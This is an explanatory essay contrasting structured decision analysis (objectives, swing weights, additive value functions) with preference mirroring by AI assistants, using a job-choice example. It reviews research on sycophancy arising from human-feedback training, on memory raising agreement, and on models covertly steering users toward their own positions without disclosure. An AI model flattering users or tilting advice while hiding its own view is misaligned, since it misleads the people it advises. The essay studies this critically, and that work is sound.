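# Can AI assistants do structured decision analysis instead of mirroring preferences?

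## What does a decision analyst do, and what is preference mirroring?

Decision analysis is the professional practice of breaking a choice into objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs, then recombining them to see which alternative best serves the person choosing. It developed in American universities and consulting firms in the 1960s, and its clients have mostly been companies and governments. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether to change jobs, where to put their savings and whether to have an operation, questions for which few people would ever have hired an analyst. An assistant can work through such a choice as an analyst would, or it can mirror the user's preference by choosing the option the user already seems to favour and supplying reasons for it.

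Suppose a user asks whether to stay in her job or join a startup. Her current job pays 80,000 a year and leaves her four free evenings a week. The startup offers 110,000, with no free evenings. She writes that the offer feels like the chance she has been waiting for, and that she has more or less drafted her resignation. Her question is open, but she clearly has a leaning, meaning an option she favours before any analysis begins.

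An assistant that mirrors her enthusiasm can point out that the startup pays 30,000 more, that early employees learn fast and that she can look for another job if the company folds, and then give tips on negotiating a start date. Each of these points may be true. But if she had written that she was dreading the move, the assistant could have argued the opposite about the same two jobs, citing free evenings and the failure rate of young companies.

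Before giving an opinion on the startup, an analyst would ask what she wants from the next couple of years of work, what makes this offer feel like her chance, and whether these two jobs are really the only ones open to her.

### Where the method comes from

The mathematics behind decision analysis is older than the practice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational choice among gambles with known probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where people have only their own degrees of belief. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, call such work normative and distinguish it from descriptive research on how people actually choose, which often departs from the axioms. They class decision analysis as mainly prescriptive, meaning that practitioners use the normative models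 to help people choose better, while allowing for what psychologists have learned about human judgement.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the field decision analysis, a term that appeared in print in 1966. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memoir by four of his colleagues and students, a participant in a General Electric seminar asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. In "The Foundations of Decision Analysis" (1968), he observed that specifying their own preferences often perplexes decision makers more than the mystery of their environment does. Howard and Matheson included the paper in their 1984 collection, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In "What is Decision Analysis?", from the same collection, they complain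 that people confuse the discipline with decision trees, which they say is like confusing surgery with the scalpel. They write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results.

Howard Raiffa, at Harvard, published the first textbook on decision analysis in 1968 and later thought he had got the emphasis wrong. Raiffa (2002) wrote in *Decision Analysis* that he had "completely missed the boat" because the elegance of the mathematics had led him to neglect how people identify a problem, specify objectives and generate alternatives. His doctoral student Ralph Keeney spent his career studying objectives, first in a 1976 book with Raiffa on decisions with multiple objectives and then on his own. Keeney, Raiffa and John Hammond also wrote *Smart Choices* (1999), a guide for the general public that proceeds from the problem to objectives,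 alternatives, consequences and trade-offs.

Raiffa had faced a job choice much like the user's. Harvard made him an offer in 1957, while he was at Columbia, and neither university was better on everything he cared about. He and his wife compared the two posts on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. Raiffa denied a story that, when a colleague teased him for dithering despite his expertise, he protested that this decision was for real.

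### Framing, objectives and alternatives

The analyst first settles what the choice is about. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, a decision frame consists of the alternatives open to the person (the context) and the objectives important enough to drive the choice. The user has framed her decision as "stay or join". If she is actually deciding where to work for the next two years, the frame should also include other employers.

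The analyst next identifies the user's objectives. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking*, as described in a column of the same title for oil and gas engineers, separates fundamental objectives, which matter to the person for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve a fundamental one. Suppose the user first lists pay, a short commute, free evenings, a well-funded employer and still having the job in two years. The analyst asks why she cares about each item. She wants the short commute because travel eats into her evenings, and the well-funded employer because it is less likely to let her go, so both are means objectives. When the analyst asks what makes the startup feel like her chance, she says it is mostly the money. Her fundamental objectives are therefore pay, free evenings and job security.

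The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of education. Someone who studies only to earn more treats knowledge as a means to a higher salary, while someone who enjoys knowing things treats it as an end. An analyst therefore has to ask each person and cannot rely on a generic list.

Means objectives can suggest ways of getting what one wants, but Keeney keeps them out of the evaluation because they would count the same benefit twice. If the table had a row for the commute and another for free evenings, a job close to home would get credit in both. Smith and von Winterfeldt review experiments that point to related problems. Subjects who had to weigh pollution control costs against emission levels gave the emissions more weight than their own concern about pollution-related illness could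 justify. In a study of job selection, "job security" got more weight once the researchers had split it into the stability of the firm and the person's own security within it. The way an analyst words and divides the objectives affects the weights people give them, so people don't seem to have fixed weights.

Most people skip this stage. Keeney (2021) writes that when a problem comes up, we usually select the first alternative that comes to mind if it would solve the problem. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls this habit backward because alternatives matter only as ways of achieving what we value, though he accepts that people will go back and forth between alternatives and values. A list of objectives also helps the analyst find new alternatives. Keeney suggests taking one objective at a time and asking what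 one could do to improve performance on that objective alone. For pay, the user could ask her present employer for a raise. For evenings and security together, she could look at bigger companies in the same line of work. If a larger firm then offers her 95,000 with three free evenings a week, she has a third alternative that her original question left out.

### The consequence table and the weights

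A consequence table is a grid showing how each alternative performs on each objective. Two of the user's rows are easy to fill. For security, she and the analyst estimate her chance of still having the job in two years at 95% if she stays, 55% at the startup and 85% at the larger firm. These figures are judgements, and the analyst would write down where each came from.

An analyst can handle such a risk in two ways. One is to draw a decision tree, with a branch for keeping the job and another for losing it, and follow each branch to its consequences. The other is simpler, and is used in the example here: treat the risk as a separate criterion. Phillips (2025) allows either or both in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, a review of more than fifty years of practice.

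The cells are still in three different units. *Even swaps*, an article by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, compares this to trading off apples, oranges and elephants. To make the cells comparable, the analyst scores each row from 0 for the worst level among the alternatives to 100 for the best, with the others in proportion. The larger firm's pay is halfway between 80,000 and 110,000, so it scores 50. Its three evenings out of a possible four score 75. Its 85% is 30 percentage points above the startup's figure, out of the 40 that separate the startup from the present job, so it also scores 75. Scoring in a straight line assumes that an extra thousand means as much to her at 109,000 as at 80,000. If she disagreed, the analyst would use a curve instead.

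Then she has to say how much each row counts. She can't properly judge whether money or free time matters more to her without knowing how much the options differ on each. Guidance on Oppla, a European platform for knowledge about nature-based solutions, gives the example "Which is more important, economy or environment?", which nobody can answer without knowing the size of the impacts. Money may matter a lot to someone in general but hardly at all in a choice between two salaries that differ by 500.

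Swing weights deal with this by measuring how important it is to move one objective from its worst to its best level among the alternatives, relative to the same move on the others. The analyst asks the user to imagine a job that combines the worst of everything in the table: 80,000 a year, no free evenings and a 55% chance of lasting two years. The analyst then asks which one of these she would raise to its best level. She picks pay, so the swing from 80,000 to 110,000 gets 100 points. By comparison, she gives 87.5 points to the swing from no free evenings to four, and 62.5 to the swing in security from 55% to 95%. (Real clients tend to give rounder numbers.) The points add up to 250, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 40% for pay, 35% for free evenings and 25% for security.

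Professionals put the same questions to groups. Phillips describes how a British government committee used 26 criteria to compare nine ways of storing or burying radioactive waste. Each criterion had a card showing its swing from worst to best. Participants compared the cards two at a time to find the swing that mattered most. They then set that swing at 100 and judged the other 25 against it.

The user's completed table looks like this, with the scores in brackets.

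| Objective | Weight | Stay | Startup | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per year | 40% | 80,000 (0) | 110,000 (100) | 95,000 (50) |
| Free evenings a week | 35% | 4 (100) | 0 (0) | 3 (75) |
| Chance of still having the job in two years | 25% | 95% (100) | 55% (0) | 85% (75) |
| **Weighted total** | | **60** | **40** | **65** |

### The additive value function

The bottom row comes from a formula, the additive value function:

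V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here a is an alternative, vᵢ(a) is its score on objective i, and wᵢ is the weight of that objective, with all the weights summing to 1. Staying scores 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 60. The startup scores 0.40 × 100 = 40, because it is worst on the other two objectives. The larger firm scores 20 + 26.25 + 18.75 = 65. It ranks second on every objective, and someone arguing for or against the startup would easily overlook an option like that.

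The weights also imply exchange rates, which a careful analyst reads back to the user. Thirty thousand in pay is worth 40 points and four evenings are worth 35, so one free evening a week is worth 8.75 points, or about 6,560 a year. Ten percentage points of security are worth about 4,690. The analyst asks whether she would give up an evening a week for a raise of 7,000, as the weights imply. If she wouldn't, the weights are wrong, and she should revise them before anyone looks at the totals.

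Adding up scores in this way assumes what theorists call preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs a person would accept between some of the objectives don't depend on how the alternatives stand on the rest. If the user would trade 6,560 in pay for a free evening in a safe job, she must be willing to do the same in a shaky one. The swing questions require slightly stronger independence. She has to compare the sizes of improvements, so the size of each must not depend on the level of the other objectives either. Raiffa first set out preferential independence after a summer in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, where he found that analysts often gave too little attention to competing objectives and that "the hard drove out the soft".

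The assumption can fail. Someone without savings may value extra pay much more in an insecure job than in a secure one, because she could live on the money if she lost the job. The analyst can then redefine the objectives, perhaps by replacing pay and security with the income she could count on in a bad year, or use a more complicated function that does not simply add. The additive form is a fair approximation for many personal choices, but someone has to check whether it suits the choice at hand.

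Adding the larger firm did not change the other two totals, 60 and 40, because its pay, evenings and security all fall within the ranges already in the table. An offer of 130,000 would stretch the pay range, so the analyst would have to rescore that row and ask the swing questions again. With some rival methods, adding an option can change how the others rank. Smith and von Winterfeldt recount a long quarrel over one of them, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular procedure for ranking options. In 1990 James Dyer showed that adding an exact copy of one option could make two other options change places. The procedure's defenders did not accept utility theory as the standard of comparison. Smith and von Winterfeldt side with Dyer, and it is hard to see why a user should want advice about two jobs to depend on whether a third is listed twice.

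### Testing how firm the answer is

The analyst finishes with a sensitivity analysis, changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the ranking holds. The larger firm leads by only five points, and some other sets of weights would put another option first.

Phillips illustrates the purpose of the step with a case from early in his career. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to redesign the company's best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user, but over eleven months the board had turned down every proposal. Phillips helped him build a decision tree with 50 paths, in which the new design had a slightly higher expected value than the old one (about £82 million against £77 million). Three board members disputed some of the probabilities. The old product came out ahead only when Phillips entered all three members' changes at once, and no member believed all three sets.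 The board approved the new design at that meeting, although its members never agreed on the numbers.

Phillips draws a strong rule from such work: "Never, ever tell the client what to do". The client owns both the problem and the solution, and the analyst's job is to help the client think. Raiffa, by contrast, described his own outlook as a blatantly "advice-giving orientation". The two positions are closer than they sound, because any recommendation from the user's table depends on her weights and estimates. An analyst who says "on these weights, the larger firm" has given advice but left the decision with her. Keeney similarly says that quantitative models provide insight for a decision that only people can make.

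### Preference mirroring

Preference mirroring means building advice around the user's leaning, so that the advice would change if only the leaning changed. To test an assistant for it, a researcher can rewrite just the sentences that reveal the user's leaning, so that she now dreads the startup and hopes for a reason to stay. The salaries, the evenings, the risks and everything she has said about what matters to her stay the same. The researcher then gives both versions to the assistant several times, because its answers vary from one run to the next. If it tends to recommend the startup in the first case and staying in the second, it is mirroring. The analyst's totals would be 60, 40 and 65 both times, because the additive formula has no term for her leaning.

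Researchers who run paired tests of this kind on language models have found that a user's stated opinion often changes the answer. A single reply proves little, because an assistant that recommends the startup to someone who leans that way may be doing so on the merits, and may recommend it just as firmly to someone who leans the other way. Preference mirroring is sycophancy in advice on choices. Sycophancy is a model's wider tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user, but an assistant can mirror preferences in a businesslike tone, so tone is not a reliable test.

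Good advice still depends on what the user wants, and every weight in the table came from her. Drawing out a person's objectives and the trade-offs they would accept is called value elicitation, and it takes up a large part of an analyst's time. Oppla's guidance, which analysts can use when they work with AI, warns against asking the AI what stakeholders prefer, because that information should come from the stakeholders. A leaning favors one option, whereas a value concerns consequences and counts for or against any option that has them, including one that nobody has thought of yet. This suggests a second test, in which the user's leaning stays fixed but her values change, so that she now has small children and prizes her evenings above all. If the advice stays the same, it is not based much on her values.

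Pete Wilkinson's change of mind on the waste committee shows how decision analysis differs from preference mirroring. Wilkinson, a former chair of Greenpeace in the UK, had always said he would never allow deep disposal, because all rock is fissured and radiation would inevitably escape. But deep disposal consistently ranked first, even with weights from different stakeholder groups, and he came to accept it. When Phillips asked him why, he replied, "Because all the other options are worse!" Nobody had talked him out of his concern about radiation. An adviser who mirrored his preferences would have helped him refine his case against deep disposal, and he might never have examined the alternatives so closely.

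A leaning can still carry information. If the user is disappointed to see the startup in last place, she may care about something missing from the table. Analysts use such reactions. One of Keeney's prompts for finding missing values is to ask what is good or bad about a particular alternative. She might say that she wants, for once, to build something from nothing. That would become a fourth row, with its own swing weight and a score for each of the three jobs, and the startup might well move up the ranking.

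If an assistant answers in a single message without asking anything, guesses at such a hidden value, and tilts its advice towards the startup because of that guess, it is mirroring by the definition. People often know more about what they want than they write down, which is a reason to allow such guesses, but the strict reading seems right because the user cannot correct a guess she cannot see. The assistant could instead name the value it suspects and ask her whether she holds it.

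## How far do assistants follow the user's leaning, and how far their own?

Much of the tendency to mirror preferences seems to come from training on human approval. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

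When the user who has drafted her resignation sounds excited, some raters will prefer the reply that shares her excitement. If they saw the version in which she dreads the move, the same raters might prefer the reply that argues for staying. They may have no opinion on startups and only want to be kind, but the reward model can learn from their ratings that agreeing with the user earns a high score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this can happen even when the data cover both sides of an issue evenly.

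### How training can magnify a small bias

Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the training. It multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose half of a model's original replies favour the user's leaning, the reward model gives each of those replies one point more than the others, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of a favourable reply by e, about 2.7, and the share of such replies rises from 50% to 73%. If only 2% of the original replies had favoured her leaning, the same training would have raised the share to just 5%. Training therefore changes a model's answers much more when its original replies are split than when they nearly all agree, and they are usually split on whether to leave a job.

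To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. The replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on most of the others. When the researchers drew several new replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error rose on the questions where the reward model scored it higher and fell on the rest. The experiment did not cover advice, where the pull towards agreement may well be stronger because raters can't look up whether someone should take a job the way they can look up a fact.

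Researchers at Meta examined the raters' choices directly and found a weaker bias than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply went along with the user. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so some of the apparent bias comes from raters rewarding replies that agree with true statements.

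But the exceptions matter for advice. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. People who vote for the reply they personally like seem to reward validation that a more carefully chosen panel does not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these data, so we don't know how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

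Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters, and a judge needs a written rubric. The same researchers asked a model to write rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A decision analyst would treat the user as the authority on her own values, but not on the startup's chances of survival. After training on the 20 rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random moved the model in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

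### What the assistant remembers about the user

An assistant can also pick up a leaning from what it has stored about a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited sycophantic agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the messages' fictional author. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

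Real users' histories have similar but less uniform effects. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 American students, then asked five models for personal advice after giving them summaries of those conversations. Overly agreeable advice increased by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves but not the summaries, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only where the model could infer those views.

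The same pattern appears when values conflict. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models simply take the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 out of 100 for resisting this when it had no memory of the user, but only 43 to 51 with four memory systems.

An assistant can still use information about the person it advises. A profile might record that the user values her free evenings, which an analyst would want to know, and that she has been talking about startups for months, which mainly shows which way she is leaning. An analyst would use these two facts differently, but these experiments suggest that many models don't.

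### Slanted advice, converging choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people came away from AI advice less set on what they already favoured, the reverse of what one would expect if assistants slanted their advice towards it. They recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that behavioural economists often study. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, choosing how much of three dollars to give to a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by 5,000 dollars but cause 10% inflation.

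After reading a task, each participant said which of two ways they were leaning. On about a third of the tasks, they then decided without help. On another third, they first talked to a baseline chatbot, whose instructions imitated the style of ChatGPT. On the rest, they talked to a more sycophantic version, which was instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat lasted about three minutes. It opened with a pre-written message that described the task and the participant's leaning, and the participant could edit this message.

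To measure the slant, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and had another language model mark which ones came up. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Some of that could have come from what participants typed, so the researchers also sent the chatbot just the ready-made openings, in pairs that differed only in the leaning. The gap was still 23 points, which shows that the baseline chatbot mirrored participants' leanings, at least in the arguments it chose.

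The choices, however, moved closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number (such as giving away more money) chose numbers about 1.03 standard deviations higher than those who leaned towards a lower one. After the baseline chat, the first group's choices were 0.11 lower and the second group's were 0.10 higher, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten were at least marginally significant individually. In one task, about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, the two groups moved apart by a marginally significant amount. Of 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% predicted that conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices apart.

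Sycophancy still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's side. After talking to it, people with opposite leanings were only 0.03 standard deviations closer than with no chat, which is indistinguishable from no change. The extra flattery and one-sidedness cancelled nearly all of the convergence but did not drive people further apart.

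Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats worked because they gave people information. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when conversations contained more objective facts. They suggest the slant did less harm than one might expect because people allow for it. Someone whose friend likes all her plans can still learn something from a lukewarm response. In their formal model, users who know how sycophantic an assistant is can correct for the sycophancy in its advice, and it distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they expect. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot did worse, and why people who use AI at least weekly converged more than people who use it less.

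The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, as the authors say, but they find little support for some alternatives. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. Chats in which the AI asked more questions did not produce more convergence either. This may be only weak evidence against decision analysis, which relies heavily on questions, because a three-minute chat with replies of about two sentences leaves little room for drawing out anyone's values.

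### Other models, and what users want

The economists also checked whether the chatbots people use at home favor the user's leaning more than those in the experiment. They sent their 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less slanted than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none was as slanted as its more sycophantic one. The slant has shown no significant trend since 2024.

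Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again (a marginally significant difference). These effects are tiny and don't show that people dislike sycophancy. People may already be getting about as much of it as they like. Participants wanted AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer and less often on moral ones.

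The tasks limit what one can conclude about bigger decisions. Participants had first seen each problem a few minutes earlier, most had no more than a few dollars at stake, and the task description contained nearly everything they needed to know. Someone who has already drafted a resignation letter is probably harder to persuade. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may reinforce leanings more strongly where people's identities are involved.

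Convergence may not always be good. Two people estimating the same tax bill should reach similar answers, but if they split their savings differently because only one of them can tolerate losses, an analyst would leave that difference alone. On the tasks without a correct answer, participants became more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves, but nobody compared those choices with what they valued. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy doesn't trap people in their first leaning, but weaker evidence that the advice suited them.

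### A darker result on personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the forum's users had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial assistants do, and half got one that disapproved. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better,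 trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with not chatting. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorses with one that disapproves, so their gap could come from endorsement making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. They left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's nearest equivalent is the comparison between their two chatbots. There too the more sycophantic one did worse, leaving people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline chatbot did.

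The findings on what users like are also compatible. People preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that told them off, but they did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to the usual one.

Some disagreement remains over whether users discount what a sycophantic assistant tells them, as the economists' explanation requires. In another of the experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much, and many participants in the research described sycophantic models as objective or fair. People may discount flattery about a savings plan more readily than flattery about their own conduct. The assistant also has less to offer in a quarrel. It can draw on a good deal of information about savings accounts and tax, but it has only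 the user's side of an argument with their sister. Another difference is that the economists recorded decisions, many of them with real money attached, while Cheng and colleagues recorded feelings and intentions.

Deciding about a job is in some ways closer to the economists' tasks, because facts could change the person's mind. But a job can be part of who she is, and then the quarrels may be the better guide.

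### When the assistant has a side of its own

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by steering everyone towards the same answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both failures at once. They wrote or adapted 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI, each with two opposing answers, and put them to six models in four framings:

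- **Forced choice:** the model has to pick one of the two answers. The researchers treat its pick as the model's own position.
- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one answer.
- **Hypothetical:** the user says that someone has asked them the question, mentions a leaning and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user has to make the decision personally, mentions a leaning and wants the same help.

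The model's "position" is only what it picks when forced, so the term does not imply that it believes anything. Outside the forced choice, the researchers ran every question with the user on each side. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that positive numbers always favour the model's own position. Each question therefore gives a pair of scores: s₁ when the request or the leaning agrees with the model's position, and s₂ when it goes against it. From these they calculate

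own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose an invented model picks "stay" when forced to choose between the user's present job and the startup. If she leans towards staying, its reply clearly favours staying and scores +3. If she leans towards the startup, its reply mildly favours the startup and scores −1. Own influence is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so on average the advice sits one point towards staying. Ask influence is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so her leaning moves the advice two points in either direction. A model that fully followed her leaning would score +4 and −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that always firmly recommended its own pick would score +4 both times, for an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

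When asked for advocacy, all six models behaved almost identically. They argued whichever side the user requested, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence near zero. They differed widely when the user wanted help thinking. The table gives their averages on the policy questions in the hypothetical framing.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
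| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user's leaning. Grok gave its own position much more weight. On whether governments should cancel student debt, all six of its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, but Muse often left out a strong position, while Sonnet rarely had one. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

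Since every model could argue either side on request, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to how each company trains its models. The models held back most on policy and pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions. When the user faced the decision personally, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed the same.

A high own influence isn't necessarily a fault. An adviser with good reasons to think one option better should say so to everybody. The researchers picked questions without an agreed answer, but some questions come close to having one, such as whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing. The measure cannot separate a sound judgement from an arbitrary preference. It does show that factors other than the user's leaning can sway advice.

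### Steering without saying so

Users can allow for an adviser's opinion more easily if they know about it. In the hypothetical framing, 31% of replies criticised the user's leaning one-sidedly, and 85% of those presented no view as the model's own. The share that did was 42% for Sonnet, 9% for GPT and zero for Muse. One-sided criticism was also more common when the user leaned against the model's position (46% of replies) than when the user leaned towards it (16%).

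Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which seems too strong for some of the replies. Grok disclosed a view in only 1% of its critical replies by this count, but anyone who reads "No" at the top of an answer will see that the assistant disagrees. Such replies count as undisclosed because Grok presents its verdict as plain fact.

The less obvious cases are more troubling. One question was whether a small software team should keep its code in a single repository or in several. Sonnet's own pick was a single repository. It offered to "pressure-test" both users' leanings, which sounds like what an analyst would do. But it told the user who favoured several repositories why that case gets weaker for small teams, and told the user who favoured one why that case is strong. Neither user could have noticed the tilt without seeing the other's reply. The judges scored the replies at +2.5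 and +2.0 towards Sonnet's pick, which gives an own influence of 2.25 and an ask influence of −0.25.

For the three models with public weights, the researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether the user's stated side matched the model's own. On the policy questions, Ministral followed the user more closely than any other model did, yet a probe could recover Ministral's own position with 88% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline. A probe trained on one framing also worked on the others. So a model can carry information about its own position even when its advice hardly reflects it.

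The researchers tested whether this information affects the advice by using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes. They pushed each model away from its own position. Qwen's replies in the hypothetical framing moved from an average of +1.29 to −1.76, which put them on the opposite side. Ministral's replies also switched sides, but Muse's did not. A random push of the same size changed little. The same steering barely changed what the models wrote when told which side to argue, which suggests that the information affects their advice but not the arguments they write on instruction.

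The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong left 96% readable and had a similar but smaller effect. The probes may also be detecting something broader than agreement, such as how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character. Outsiders can't run these tests on GPT, Grok or Claude because their weights are not public. A separate problem is whether a user could learn any of this from a model's written reasoning.

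### Why less mirroring is not enough

A developer could stop an assistant from mirroring by training it to ignore users' leanings. Its ask influence would fall to zero, and it would pass the paired test for mirroring. But if it had also picked up a general preference for secure jobs, it would tell the user to stay in hers whether she has small children and values her evenings or has savings and wants to build something from scratch. Its advice would be consistent and perhaps well argued, but it would have little to do with her circumstances or priorities.

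Measuring the two influences would not reveal this, because the prompts in the experiment included the user's leaning but not what she cared about. A test that changed only her values would detect it, and half the difference between the two scores would show how far those values move the advice. An assistant that refuses to give a verdict doesn't solve the problem either. It can score zero on both influences while the user learns nothing about which job would suit her. To help her choose, it first has to find out what she wants from a job.

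## Can a model list the right objectives and propose good alternatives?

When asked to list their objectives, people facing an important decision tend to leave out about half of the ones that matter to them. An assistant that could supply the missing ones would already be useful.

### What people leave out

In the first of their 2008 studies, Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to imagine choosing a school and write down every objective that seemed relevant. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them personally, and matched these against what they had written. The 62 students who completed the exercise ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had written down only 6.0 of those.

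Many of the forgotten objectives were important. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five they ranked highest. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked the objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Of this group, 35% had failed to write down the objective they now ranked first.

Those students had already chosen their schools. For the third study, the researchers recruited students who were looking for a summer internship, gave them a week to think, reminded them partway through and encouraged them to ask other people. The 28 who finished still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and that of their own at 7.4. The researchers had also included a decoy objective, about mentoring other employees,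 which nobody had mentioned. The students rated it 2.9, so they were not simply approving of whatever they read.

These counts mix fundamental objectives with means objectives. For example, the internship list included "Enhances my resume", but most students presumably want a better resume because it leads to jobs. An analyst would remove such items before building a table, and the studies don't show what share of the remaining objectives people miss.

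### Why they leave it out, and what helps

The same three researchers looked for causes and remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They asked 94 students to list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them 36 possible objectives, and asked why they had missed so many. In 49% of the 78 usable answers, students blamed thinking too narrowly, and in 36% they blamed thinking too little. The earlier data also suggested narrow thinking. When the researchers sorted the master list for choosing a school into four categories, students had produced an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If categories had made no difference, the figures would have been about 1.8 and 1.4.

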